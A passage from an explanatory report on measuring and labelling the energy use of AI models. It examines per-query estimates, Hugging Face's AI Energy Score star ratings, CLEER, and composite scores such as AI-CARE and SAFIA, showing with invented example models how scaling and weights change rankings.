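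Bahi then adjusts the estimates so that they all cover both the server and the building, multiplying those that count only the chips by 1.72 and those that count the server but not the building by 1.13. The first factor is the ratio of Google's 0.24 Wh to the 0.14 Wh that its chips use. Multiplying Google's own narrow figure of 0.10 Wh by 1.72 gives 0.17 Wh, well short of 0.24, because the narrow figure came from unusually busy machines and a boundary adjustment can't correct for that difference.

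Bahi attributes most of the disagreement between published figures to differences in boundaries and in the work being done. The results suggest that the work matters more, because the 33 estimates for a short chat answer still differ by a factor of 100 on the common boundary. The range narrows to 0.24–0.42 Wh only when Bahi keeps the five estimates for the default ChatGPT or Gemini model, or for a generic large-scale service.

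The typical values for different tasks are much further apart:

| Task | Typical energy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 |
| Answer with step-by-step reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 |
| Short video | 124 Wh | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 |

The agent figure is the least reliable because it comes from one analyst's own usage logs and an assumed, not measured, energy use per token. Even so, it would have to be several hundred times too high for an agent's task to use no more energy than a chat answer.

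### When an institution multiplies the typical figure

*Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) estimates that a university would count less than a third of its AI electricity use if it multiplied a typical figure, such as 0.24 Wh, by the number of messages its staff and students send. The typical figure misses the heaviest tenth of requests, which use about 60% of the electricity. Counting messages also misses the extra calls that software makes to the model in the background.

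Garland and Heneghan built a simulation that draws requests of different lengths from six kinds of work, from general chat to deep problem solving, and calculates the energy each would take on modern hardware. For an Australian university with 20,000 students, it gives 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, less than two average American homes use, while simple multiplication would give about 5. In a scenario for 2030 with heavy use of agents, the total rises to 287 megawatt-hours, and the simple method underestimates it by a factor of 15.

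These results depend on assumptions about how people use AI and on four hypothetical models, because the providers don't publish the real data. The plausible range for the 17.3 runs from 3.1 to 47.1, which is wider than the correction. Garland and Heneghan's summary puts the present-day error at a factor of 3.4, while a box in the same paper gives a range of two to six. The direction of the error is much more certain than its size. An ordinary mix of prompts can produce such an error, as with the invented company above, whose average was four times its published median.

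### Rules and forms for disclosure

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models use, as The Decoder reports, and regulators may consider energy use when deciding whether a model poses a "systemic risk". Providers must give the documentation to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it, so buyers may not see it. Providers may estimate the energy from the computing they used, and the Act doesn't specify which energy uses to count or require a figure per answer. Under the Act's timetable, the duty began in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to enforce it began in August 2026.

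In the United States, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 is still a bill, so it does not require anyone to disclose anything. An earlier bill of the same name, from 2024, would have set up a voluntary reporting system.

Mistral wants a common standard and a scoring system that buyers could use. *Towards Sustainability Model Cards* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) proposes reporting a model's footprint in its model card, a short document that describes the model's purpose, data and performance. The expanded card adds the energy, carbon and water for training and for each task the model performs, along with the hardware, its location, the energy sources and any carbon offsets. The card uses a structured format that software can read, so a program could search for the lowest-carbon model that does a given job.

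Their software checks that the card has the right units and categories, but it doesn't check the arithmetic. In their example, a text-generation task uses 12.3 Wh of electricity at 570 grams per kilowatt-hour. That should emit 7.01 grams, but the card lists 7.12. The error is trivial, but the software wouldn't catch a larger one either.

A bigger problem is that the card has no place to record how long the answer was, or whether a figure counts idle machines, cooling, hardware manufacture or water at power stations. Google could enter 0.26 millilitres and Mistral 45, and a program that sorted models by water use would put Gemini first without warning that the two figures were counted differently. Bahi's five boundary fields would record some of this information if the card adopted them, but it would also need fields for off-site water, accounting method and answer length.

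## The AI Energy Score and other labels

Google and Mistral measured their own services in different ways, so buyers can't easily compare the results. The AI Energy Score avoids this by running every model through the same test on the same type of chip. Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public library of AI models, launched it in February 2025 with Salesforce, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) covers 166 models and introduces a label with one to five stars, like those on household appliances.

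### One test for every model

Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* covers ten common tasks. Five involve text, such as writing, summarising and answering questions about a passage. Four involve images, and one is speech recognition. For each task the team drew 1,000 queries from three public datasets. Each model runs them ten times on Nvidia H100 chips, one query at a time. The score is the average energy the chips use for 1,000 queries, in watt-hours. The software also records the energy used by the server's processor and memory, but the score excludes this because it varies between machines.

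Text-generation models fall into three size classes: up to 20 billion parameters, up to 66 billion, and larger. The two limits are meant to match what fits on one gaming card and on one H100. They are right only if the parameters are stored as 8-bit numbers. The test uses 16-bit numbers, for which the project's own formula gives limits of 10 and 33 billion.

Running one query at a time tests all models under the same conditions, but commercial services save energy by processing queries in batches. In a reasoning test that the project added later, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, used 12.8 Wh per answer. ML.ENERGY measured about 0.6 Wh per reasoning answer for a model ten times as large, with 128 requests in each batch. The questions and answer lengths differed, but batching probably explains much of the gap.

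Some of the differences between models may also come from the set-up. In the February 2025 results, a SmolLM model with 135 million parameters used almost as much energy (7.28 Wh) as one with 1.7 billion (7.64 Wh), probably because a single query barely occupies an H100, which draws a good deal of power anyway. Among bigger models, energy use can rise much faster than size. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters used 31 times as much energy as Yi-1.5, which has about half as many, probably because the larger model has to run on several chips that spend much of their time waiting for each other. Both effects would be smaller on a busy service, so its ranking of models could differ from the leaderboard's.

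### How a model loses stars without changing

To award stars, the project takes the lowest and highest energy use in a class and divides the range between them into five equal bands. These are fifths of the range and not of the number of models, so the bands can hold very different numbers of models. In February 2025 the smallest text-generation class ran from 1.31 Wh for DistilGPT2 to 28.74 Wh for Microsoft's Phi-4, which makes each band about 5.5 Wh wide. The AI Energy Score results from that month fit these bands exactly:

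| Stars | Energy per 1,000 queries | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.31 to 6.80 Wh | 9 |
| 4 | 6.80 to 12.28 Wh | 8 |
| 3 | 12.28 to 17.77 Wh | 5 |
| 2 | 17.77 to 23.25 Wh | 8 |
| 1 | 23.25 to 28.74 Wh | 2 |

If one model uses far more energy than the others, it can stretch the scale so much that the stars hardly distinguish the rest. On the question-answering task, the model that uses the most energy uses 178 Wh, and 15 of the 18 models have five stars, even though one of those 15 uses about 600 times as much energy as another.

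The three invented models show how much depends on the rivals. Suppose they are the only models in their class:

| Model | Energy per task | Stars with all three listed | Stars after A withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 Wh | 1 | – |
| B | 2 Wh | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 Wh | 5 | 5 |

With A on the list, the five-star band runs from 0.5 to 2.4 Wh, so B and C both get five stars although B uses four times as much energy as C. If A's developer withdraws it, the full range shrinks to 0.5–2 Wh, and B drops from five stars to one.

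Something similar could happen on the real list. In December 2025 the project added models to the smallest class, including IBM's Granite 4.0 H Tiny, which used 81.82 Wh. The new stars fit a scale that runs from 4.20 Wh, the lowest figure among the new models, to 81.82 Wh. SmolLM3, at 18.35 Wh, has five stars on that scale. Without Granite, the scale would end at 34.39 Wh and SmolLM3 would have three stars.

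According to its documentation, the AI Energy Score re-rates older models at every update, but the December 2025 leaderboard still shows February's stars next to the new ones. Llama 3.1 8B has three stars at 17.38 Wh, while SmolLM3 has five at 18.35 Wh. A buyer who looked only at the stars would pick the model that used more energy. The label shows the test date, but few people would guess that they need it to compare star ratings.

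### Version 2 and reasoning

The December 2025 update, version 2, added a test of models that reason step by step before they answer. Press reports gave different figures for the main result. Bloomberg Government's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) reported that reasoning models used 100 times as much power on average as models that lacked reasoning or had it switched off. A day later, Fortune (2025) published almost the same opening paragraphs but gave the figure as 30 times. Bloomberg may have corrected its number in between.

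The project's leaderboard lists the energy for each model and gives no average. Its figures don't point to any single multiplier:

| Model | Comparison | Wh per 1,000 queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Thinking version against ordinary version | 277 and 267 | 1.04 |
| gpt-oss-120b | High against low reasoning effort | 8,504 and 5,313 | 1.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | High against low reasoning effort | 5,512 and 1,136 | 4.9 |
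| Qwen3-0.6B | Reasoning test against text-generation test | 547 and 11.8 | 46 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Reasoning test against text-generation test | 12,791 and 18.4 | 697 |

The first three comparisons use the same test throughout and show modest ratios. The last two compare results from different tests, which probably explains much of why their ratios are so large. Gemma 3 4B has no reasoning mode, yet it used 343 times as much energy on the reasoning test as on text generation. Llama 3.1 8B used about 63 joules per query on text generation, enough to run an H100 at full power for about a tenth of a second, so the answers in that test must have been very short.

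Answer length would also explain why a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters used only 301 Wh on the reasoning test, while one with 30 billion used 11,130 Wh. ML.ENERGY's 23-fold gap between reasoning and conversation is better evidence because it accounts for the number of tokens.

### Closed models

The project wanted to test closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, because those are the ones most people use. It offers these developers a packaged copy of the test to run on their own H100s, after which they upload the logs and vouch for the logs' accuracy. Almost none have done so. The December 2025 leaderboard has no closed GPT, Claude or Gemini models. OpenAI appears only through models whose parameters anyone can download, such as gpt-oss and the speech-recognition model Whisper. The only closed entry seems to be TextBase-70B from Salesforce, a partner in the project.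 It scored 1,722 Wh, against 1,720 Wh for Llama 3 70B.

The project has also slowed down. Hugging Face planned to update the leaderboard every six months, but version 2, scheduled for September 2025, arrived in December, and no update appears to have followed in 2026. In May, Goldman (2026, *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*) reported that the project's two leaders, Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce, had left their employers to found the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company. The rival ML.ENERGY leaderboard also covers only open-weight models. Its team found that these models' energy use varies by a factor of up to 300 on some tasks, according to Michigan Engineering (2026).

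In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of closed models, which outsiders can't measure. The team ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models, with different hardware and batch sizes. They match each closed model to the open models that perform most like it in use, and estimate its energy use from the power measurements for those models. Gemini runs on Google's own chips, so its estimate starts instead from the energy per prompt that Google published.

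Estimated energy use for the same task varies more than 30-fold between models. Top-tier models such as Claude Opus use nearly four times as much energy on average as light ones such as Claude Haiku. In Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), Gamazaychikov said he hopes any provider who thinks the estimates are wrong will publish data to prove it. According to the same article, no AI company has disclosed how its models compare in energy use.

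CLEER's weak point is its matching, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a closed model responds quickly because it is small or because its provider runs small batches on the newest chips. CLEER also gives every model the same number of tokens to process, as Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* explains, so it doesn't penalize models that write long answers. In the AI Energy Score's reasoning test, long answers seem to account for much of the difference between models.

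### What a star leaves out

Model C ranks first by watt-hours, although it gets four in ten answers wrong. Similarly, the text-generation model that uses the least energy on the real leaderboard is DistilGPT2, a small model from 2019 that would make a poor assistant today. The star ratings also leave out carbon, water and the energy used in training.

Hugging Face defends the narrow scope by arguing that outsiders can't easily verify training figures, but anyone with an H100 can repeat an inference test. Carbon and water depend on where a model runs, and users can calculate them from the energy score with local figures. The documentation tells users to look up accuracy and speed separately and weigh them against the energy score.

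That defence works well for carbon and water, since a single figure for every location would mislead, but less well for accuracy. The label shows the model's name, energy, task, test date, hardware and stars but not its accuracy, so someone who sees only the label can't weigh energy against accuracy. Hugging Face also suggests that governments could require a minimum efficiency rating for widely used models, and it offers companies a draft contract clause that obliges suppliers to provide a score. A law that set a minimum for efficiency but not for accuracy could exclude model A and allow model C. Because the ratings are relative, a model could also drop below the legal minimum when a model that uses more energy left the list.

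### Letter grades and the weighted median

Researchers at TU Dortmund University in Germany have worked on labels that combine energy with other qualities. In 2022 members of the group proposed a "care label" for machine-learning methods, modelled on the washing instructions in clothes. A separate team released GAISSALabel, a tool that generates energy labels for models, in 2024. Fischer, Jakobs and Morik (2023), in *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks*, graded ten simple classification methods on ten datasets. They start by dividing each measurement by that of a reference model:

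index = (model's value ÷ reference's value)^σ

The exponent σ is 1 if higher values are better, as with accuracy, and −1 if lower values are better, as with energy. An index above 1 therefore means the model beats the reference. On a dataset about forest types, logistic regression used 5.7 joules and the reference used about 7.7, so logistic regression had an energy index of 1.34. Its index for F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against missed cases, was 1.03.

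Each index then becomes a grade from A to E. A model's overall grade is the weighted median of these grades, which is the grade at which the weights, added up from the best grade to the worst, reach half of their total.

The method can grade the three invented models if model B is the reference. Suppose grade A starts at an index of 1.5, B at 1.1, C at 0.9 and D at 0.6, and anything lower gets an E. These boundaries are also invented.

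| Model | Accuracy | Energy | Price | Equal weights | 60% on accuracy | 60% on energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.13, grade B | 0.20, grade E | 0.25, grade E | Grade E | Grade B | Grade E |
| Model B | 1.00, grade C | 1.00, grade C | 1.00, grade C | Grade C | Grade C | Grade C |
| Model C | 0.75, grade D | 4.00, grade A | 0.50, grade E | Grade D | Grade D | Grade A |

Model B wins with equal weights, model A wins when accuracy has 60% of the weight, and model C wins when energy does. A measurement with more than half the weight determines the grade alone. The size of a lead doesn't matter. Model A would get the same E for energy whether it used five times as much as model B or five hundred times as much. This prevents one exceptional result from making up for poor ones, as it can in a weighted sum of the measurements.

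Fischer and colleagues sort their eight measurements into three equally weighted groups: complexity (such as the number of parameters), quality, and resources (energy and running time). Small models tend to do well on both complexity and resources, which make up two thirds of the weight, so they can get a top grade without being accurate. In a test of whether two photographs show the same person, the winning method got an overall A with an F1 score of 52.9%, little better than tossing a coin. Its low score barely hurt its grade because the reference method scored only about 58%. A minimum accuracy requirement would have excluded both methods.

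### Whether labels change choices

Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people, mostly software developers or engineers who worked with AI, about labels of this kind. The interviewers first asked about the participants' work, then showed them labels grading two image classifiers on energy, accuracy, speed and robustness, and then compared the labels with other ways of reporting on a model, such as research papers and model cards.

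The participants liked the labels, and more than 50 of their remarks described how a label could help with a decision. Some misread robustness as a sign that a model rarely makes things up, when here it meant resistance to deliberately altered images. The overall grade caused confusion 20 times, often because people couldn't see how it was derived from the separate measurements. One asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" An engineer liked being able to adjust the weights because, if he knew what his boss wanted, he could set them to match and then pull out the label, which would justify a choice somebody had already made.

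The study's evidence that labels change priorities is thin. At the start of the interviews, people who talked about performance mostly meant accuracy. After seeing the labels, they mentioned energy as often as accuracy, 20 times each, which Fischer and colleagues describe as a nudge. But the interviewers had just asked them to rate the importance of the four properties on the label, including energy. Nobody chose a model during the study, so it can't show whether a label would change what people use. Fischer and colleagues also acknowledge that recruiting through social media probably attracted people who already liked the idea, and that participants may have wanted to please the labels' designers. Five of the 16 had worked with at least one of the researchers.

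A study at the University of Glasgow should provide better evidence because it will record what people do. *Scoring and Gamification to Encourage Sustainable Use of Compute Clusters* (MacDonald, McCaig and colleagues, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 100 for researchers who share a cluster of AI chips. Researchers score higher for using most of the capacity they reserve, choosing chips that others leave idle, and running jobs when the grid is relatively clean. About 35 researchers will spend three weeks with each of four versions of the cluster's control page: the usual one, one with raw energy and carbon figures, one with the score, and one that turns the score into a forest whose trees wither when it falls. The software will log which jobs they submit and when, and 10 to 15 of them will give interviews afterwards.

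The paper sets out the design and has no results yet. With 35 people, only a large effect would stand out from ordinary variation in their work, and habits from one three-week period may carry over into the next. The score averages over jobs, so a researcher who runs twice as many at the same quality gets the same score despite using twice the energy. MacDonald and colleagues recognise that they have no way to judge whether a job was worth running, which is part of this problem.

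Nobody has yet shown that a label for AI models saves energy, but *Small is Sufficient* estimates how much energy people could save by choosing smaller models. If, for each common task, everyone using a larger model switched to a small one that performs nearly as well as the best, AI's energy use would fall by 27.8%. In 2025 that would have saved 31.9 terawatt-hours, about 7% of what all data centres used that year. If everyone switched to the best-performing model instead, energy use would rise by 111%.

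The savings vary widely by task. They exceed 80% in speech recognition, where the most popular models are large and much smaller ones do nearly as well. Speech recognition also loses the most quality, at 5.7%. Average quality across all tasks would rise by 4%, because many people still use old models that are bigger and worse than the recommended ones.

The estimate is weakest for the uses that probably consume the most energy. It weights tasks by how often people download models from Hugging Face, but someone can download a model once and run it a billion times, or never. Download counts also leave out GPT and Claude, which people use without downloading. For text generation, the study replaces a 73-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one that gets nearly the same benchmark score, but a programmer with a hard problem might well notice the difference. The estimate also ignores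 any rebound effect.

A label would achieve only part of this saving. Some buyers already choose cheaper models, and CLEER's estimates suggest that the cheaper of two models also uses less energy in about four comparisons out of five. An energy label would give those buyers new information mainly in the remaining one in five. If a label persuaded one user in ten to switch, and those users were typical, AI's energy use would fall by about 3%.

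## AI-CARE and SAFIA, two formulas for a single score

Users of the AI Energy Score have to look up accuracy and weigh it against energy themselves. A composite score combines measures with a formula, so everyone gets the same ranking. AI-CARE, published in February 2026, combines accuracy with carbon. SAFIA, published that September, combines nine environmental indicators and leaves accuracy out. Both are easier to judge after looking at the simplest formula, which divides accuracy by energy or carbon.

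### Dividing accuracy by energy

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) defines two such ratios for language models. Accuracy per watt is average accuracy divided by average power, and accuracy per joule is average accuracy divided by the energy used per query. The two can rank machines differently, since a machine that draws less power may take longer and use more energy. Accuracy per joule is the more relevant ratio for a buyer who pays for electricity.

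Eimler, Erle and colleagues (2026) describe a deeper fault of ratios in *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED*. They wanted other researchers in AI in education to publish emissions, since only 85 of the 396 papers at the field's 2025 conference gave any computing cost. Their software reports "carbon per accuracy", the emissions from training a model divided by its accuracy. They warn that this measure "will likely reward under-trained models", because accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off while emissions keep growing.

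To see the effect, suppose accuracy follows the curve that Eimler and colleagues use, 1 − e^(−kt), where t is the emissions so far and k is how efficiently the model learns. With k set to 1 per kilogram:

| Training emissions | Accuracy | Carbon per accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 9.5% | 1.05 kg |
| 1 kg | 63% | 1.58 kg |
| 3 kg | 95% | 3.16 kg |

Lower carbon per accuracy is better, so the model that has barely started training ranks first. A program that guesses between two equally common classes is right half the time with no training, so its score is zero and no trained model can beat it.

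Eimler and colleagues suggest reporting k = −ln(1 − accuracy) ÷ emissions instead. (Their printed formula omits the minus sign, which would make k negative.) In the table above, k is 1 in every row, so stopping early brings no advantage. But k is infinite at 100% accuracy, which is probably why they instead report the emissions needed to reach 100% on an easy test that their own model passed perfectly.

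Johnson (2026) proposes another fix, the Green AI Score, in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*. It gives 100 to the model that uses the least energy per successful answer and proportionally less to the others, then multiplies each score by the model's pass rate divided by the best model's pass rate. Johnson calls this a quality gate, but it only lowers scores and sets no minimum pass rate.

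The table below shows the scores the invented models get from the three formulas, using energy per task in each. Eimler and colleagues designed k for training, but it is used for a different purpose in the second row.

| Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy points per watt-hour | 9 | 40 | 120 |
| −ln(1 − accuracy) ÷ watt-hours | 0.23 | 0.80 | 1.83 |
| Green AI Score | 7.5 | 30 | 67 |

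C, the least accurate model, ranks first all three times. The repairs shrink its lead over A from thirteenfold to eight- or ninefold, but accuracy can rise only from 60% to 100% while energy use differs by a factor of 20, so energy determines the ranking. As with any such ratio, the ranking is useful only to someone who can spot a wrong answer and try again.

Johnson has scored only two models, GPT-4o-mini at 100 and DeepSeek-Chat at 5.7. The energy figures behind those scores are estimates, based mainly on the number of tokens and the size of the model, and they are far too low to be realistic. The estimate for an answer of about 20 tokens from GPT-4o-mini is 0.0066 joules, whereas ML.ENERGY measured 0.151 joules for a single token from Qwen 3 32B. Johnson offers the estimates only for comparing the two models.

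### AI-CARE

Santosh, Baride and Rizk (2026), in *AI-CARE*, add where the ratios divide:

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × (1 − carbon)

Before adding the terms, AI-CARE applies min-max normalisation, which sets the lowest value among the tested models to 0 and the highest to 1. The formula subtracts normalised carbon from 1 because less carbon is better. The weight α is accuracy's share of the score and defaults to 0.5.

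AI-CARE's software samples a model's electricity use while it trains and runs. Where it can't measure this, it estimates it from the number of calculations, the number of memory accesses and the time taken. It then multiplies the energy by 400 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, wherever the computer is. Using the same figure everywhere makes results comparable between countries, but it also means that models rank in the same order on carbon as on energy, as they did in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

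Santosh and colleagues prefer to show the results as a curve, and offer the score for when someone needs a single ranking. Each model is a point on a chart, with emissions on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. The models on the Pareto front form the upper left edge, which shows how much extra carbon each gain in accuracy requires.

They tested the method on five sets of pictures, from handwritten digits (MNIST) to a 100-class selection from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The models included simple networks, convolutional networks (the traditional design for images) and small transformers (the design behind language models). On the digits and other easy pictures, small models got the best scores. On CIFAR-100, a harder set, deeper networks were only slightly more accurate than compact ones and emitted several times as much carbon.

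That result points in the same direction as the findings on breast scans and speech recognition, but the set-up probably exaggerates it. Every model trained for only ten passes through the data with the same settings, and large networks often need more training or different settings to do their best. Santosh and colleagues chose the short training to compare models rather than to reach peak accuracy. The carbon total also combines training and inference, and training probably accounts for most of it, as in the experiment by Garrab and colleagues. A hospital that will run a classifier for years needs a score that gives more weight to inference.

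The unit on the charts is doubtful too. The carbon axis extends to 1,000 kilograms. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, emitting that much would take 2,500 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 400-watt graphics card for 260 days, so the unit is more likely grams. The scores would be the same either way, because the rescaling removes the unit.

Santosh and colleagues also calculated every score four times, using accuracy, precision, recall and F1 in turn. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are right, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds. Accuracy and F1 mostly gave the same ranking, but precision and recall changed it in several cases. The winner therefore depends on the AI-CARE user's choice of performance measure as well as the weight, though only the weight appears as a number in the formula.

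Rescaling can also make small differences look large. If three models classify digits with 98%, 98.5% and 99% accuracy, their rescaled accuracies are 0, 0.5 and 1. With α at 0.5, that one-point gap counts as much as the carbon gap between the cleanest and dirtiest models, even if the dirtiest emits a hundred times as much.

### How the weights pick the winner

With energy standing in for carbon, the formula gives these results for the three invented models. The headings give the weight on accuracy first.

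| Model | Rescaled accuracy | Rescaled energy (1 is best) | 50/50 | 80/20 | 10/90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | **0.80** | 0.10 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.84 | **0.75** | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | **0.90** |

B's rescaled accuracy, for example, is (80 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or 0.67, and its rescaled energy is (10 − 2) ÷ (10 − 0.5), or 0.84. B scores highest at equal weights because it does fairly well on both measures. A scores highest when accuracy has 80% of the weight, and C scores highest when energy has 90%.

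B comes first whenever accuracy has between 19% and 72% of the weight, so two people with quite different priorities could still both choose it.

A weighted product multiplies the rescaled measurements instead of adding them. B would score highest with this method at any weights, because A has a 0 for energy, C has a 0 for accuracy, and a single 0 makes the product 0. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, proposes a formula between the sum and the product, which compares each of an option's results with that option's average before adding them up.

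### A fourth model that nobody would choose

Model D is 88% accurate and uses 100 Wh per task. It is less accurate than A and uses ten times as much energy, so no buyer should want it. But adding D changes every other model's energy score, because D now sets the top of the energy scale, even though the weights stay at 50/50.

| Model | Rescaled accuracy | Rescaled energy | Score without D | Score with D |
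|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | **0.95** |
| B | 0.67 | 0.98 | **0.75** | 0.83 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.93 | 0.00 | – | 0.47 |

A overtakes B. The energy scores of A, B and C now lie between 0.90 and 1.00, so accuracy decides the order even though energy still has half the weight. The developer of A could enter D on purpose to get this result.

Decision theorists call this rank reversal. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) defines it as a change in the order of the options when the set of options changes, and notes that it can violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a basic rule of rational choice. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its study to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding an inferior or nearly identical option could reorder the others in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular method for decisions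 with several criteria. Edalatpanah produced the same effect with min-max scaling in an example about choosing a supplier, where adding an option that was worse on every criterion made three pairs of the other options change places.

Saaty and Vargas defended such reversals by arguing that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. Their defence fails here because D changes neither A's 10 Wh nor the buyer's electricity bill. It may hold when the new option provides information. For example, a shopper who sees the price of a very expensive wine might reasonably reconsider what counts as expensive.

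How often this would happen on a real list is less clear. Mehditabar, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025), in *Smart but Costly?*, rated 22 code-writing models from 1 to 5 on accuracy and energy together, using min-max scaling. When they removed each model in turn and rated the rest again, the ratings moved by less than a tenth of a point on average. However, all their models had nine billion parameters or fewer, and a list that included very large models would be more likely to contain a model like D.

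A fixed scale prevents the problem. Suppose accuracy runs from 0 to 100% and energy from 0 to 20 Wh, whatever models are on the list. B then scores 0.85, C 0.79 and A 0.70, and adding D changes none of these scores. But somebody has to choose the 20 Wh limit. If the energy scale ran to 100 Wh, A would come first with 0.90, ahead of B with 0.89. The upper limit affects the ranking much as the weights do, but readers are much less likely to notice it.

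### Other formulas, other winners

*Performance is not All You Need* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each model independently of its rivals. It converts energy into a score that starts at 1 and shrinks exponentially as consumption grows, then combines that score with accuracy through a harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. The paper also reports results from other formulas, and in its test on ImageNet pictures, three different models come first depending on the formula. Accuracy divided by energy ranks EfficientNet first, although it is the least accurate model at 70.28%. The paper's own formula ranks SwinTransformer first, at 84.30%. An older formula, which divides accuracy by the logarithm of the energy, ranks GcViT first, the most accurate model at 90.40%.

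The older formula gives EfficientNet a score of −674.52 because it takes the logarithm of energy in kilowatt-hours, which is negative for any value below one. Measuring in watt-hours would give a completely different score. Li and colleagues report two scores for GcViT under their formula, 26.58 and 40.07, with the same accuracy and energy. SwinTransformer scores 39.20, so which model ranks higher depends on which GcViT score is right.

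Mehditabar and colleagues propose two ratings, which can give very different results. The first measures how far a model is from a perfect result on both accuracy and energy efficiency. It would give B four points out of five, and A and C two each. The second fits a curve for the accuracy expected at each level of energy efficiency, and rates models by how far they exceed it. On a test of summarising code, IBM's granite-8b-code-base-4k was the most accurate model but one of the least efficient. It got two points from the first rating and five from the second.

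The top model varied most from measure to measure in *DeCEAT* (Kumari and Deb, 2026), which compared five small language models that write software tests. Each came first under at least one measure. DeepSeek-Coder had the lowest emissions per run, Mistral-7B tested the most code per gram emitted, Llama 3 covered the most code for its time and carbon, Qwen2.5 was the most consistent, and Phi-3.5 ranked first on an index that combines speed, carbon and consistency.

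One of their formulas has an adjustable weight, β. They write that values above 1 favour quality, but in the formula as printed a large β favours low emissions and speed, so a user who raised β to find the best tests would be giving quality less weight.

### SAFIA's nine indicators

Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, cover much more of the environment. Their Sustainability Assessment Framework for AI Systems, SAFIA, has nine indicators:

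| Group | Indicator | Unit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (0.36) | 1. Energy for answers | Wh per 1,000 output tokens | 0.12 |
| | 2. Energy for training | MWh per model version | 0.12 |
| | 3. Agentic multiplier | Ratio | 0.12 |
| Carbon (0.36) | 4. Emissions from answers | g CO2e per 1,000 output tokens | 0.12 |
| | 5. Embodied ÷ operational emissions | Ratio | 0.12 |
| | 6. Renewable share of electricity | % | 0.12 |
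| Water (0.20) | 7. Water used on site (WUE) | Litres per kWh | 0.10 |
| | 8. Water used by power stations | Litres per 1,000 output tokens | 0.10 |
| Electronic waste (0.08) | 9. Effective life of the hardware | Years | 0.08 |

The agentic multiplier is the energy a system uses to work through a task in many steps divided by the energy it uses to answer once. The SAFIA score is a weighted sum of the nine indicators, each rescaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) relative to a reference system. Higher values are better for indicators 6 and 9, and lower values are better for the other seven.

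SAFIA would avoid rank reversal if everyone used the same reference system, but Bahi and colleagues do not say which system to use or give the rescaling formula. A single reference system also fixes only one point on the scale, and a scale from 0 to 1 needs two. Two assessors could therefore follow the instructions and get different scores for the same service.

The paper proposing SAFIA does not apply it to a real system and leaves a case study to later work. One obstacle is that only the provider knows how much energy went into training or how soon it replaces its machines. No published result shows whether the weights produce sensible rankings.

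Some problems are visible without any data. Indicator 4 is indicator 1 multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity, and indicator 8 is indicator 1 multiplied by the grid's water use. All three therefore rank systems on the same grid in the same order, so energy per token carries a weight of 0.34 (0.12 + 0.12 + 0.10), although the table lists it as 0.12.

This double counting can decide a comparison. Suppose two services run on the same grid. The first has a perfect score on energy per token but 0 on training energy, on-site water and hardware life. The second has 0 on energy per token and perfect scores on the other three. If they tie on everything else, the first wins by 0.34 to 0.30. If SAFIA counted energy per token only once, at 0.12, the second would win easily.

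Including both indicators 4 and 8 is defensible, because climate change and water shortage are separate harms even when the same electricity causes both. The same reasoning supports adding indicator 1 only if electricity is scarce or costly in its own right, as it is for many data centres.

Indicator 5 has a worse fault. It divides embodied emissions by operational ones and treats a low result as good. If a service has 20 grams of embodied emissions for every 80 grams of operational emissions, its ratio is 0.25. Halving its electricity use would raise the ratio to 0.5 and lower its score on this indicator. Moving to a grid that emits twice as much carbon would lower the ratio to 0.125 and raise that score. The other indicators would offset this, but an eighth of the total would still reward higher emissions.

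Two other indicators reward practices that earlier sections gave reasons to doubt. Indicator 6 accepts energy certificates, which a company can buy without buying the electricity itself. Indicator 9 always favours keeping hardware longer, although on Google's figures replacing a TPU v5p with an Ironwood lowers emissions. SAFIA also has no indicators for social effects, metals or toxic waste. Metals and toxic waste caused much of the damage that Falk and colleagues found from making Nvidia's A100.

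SAFIA doesn't measure the quality, speed or price of the answers either. If the three invented models wrote equally long answers and differed only in energy, C would win again. Because its unit is 1,000 output tokens, SAFIA, like CLEER, doesn't penalise long answers. A buyer would need to set a minimum accuracy first and compare answers with the same content.

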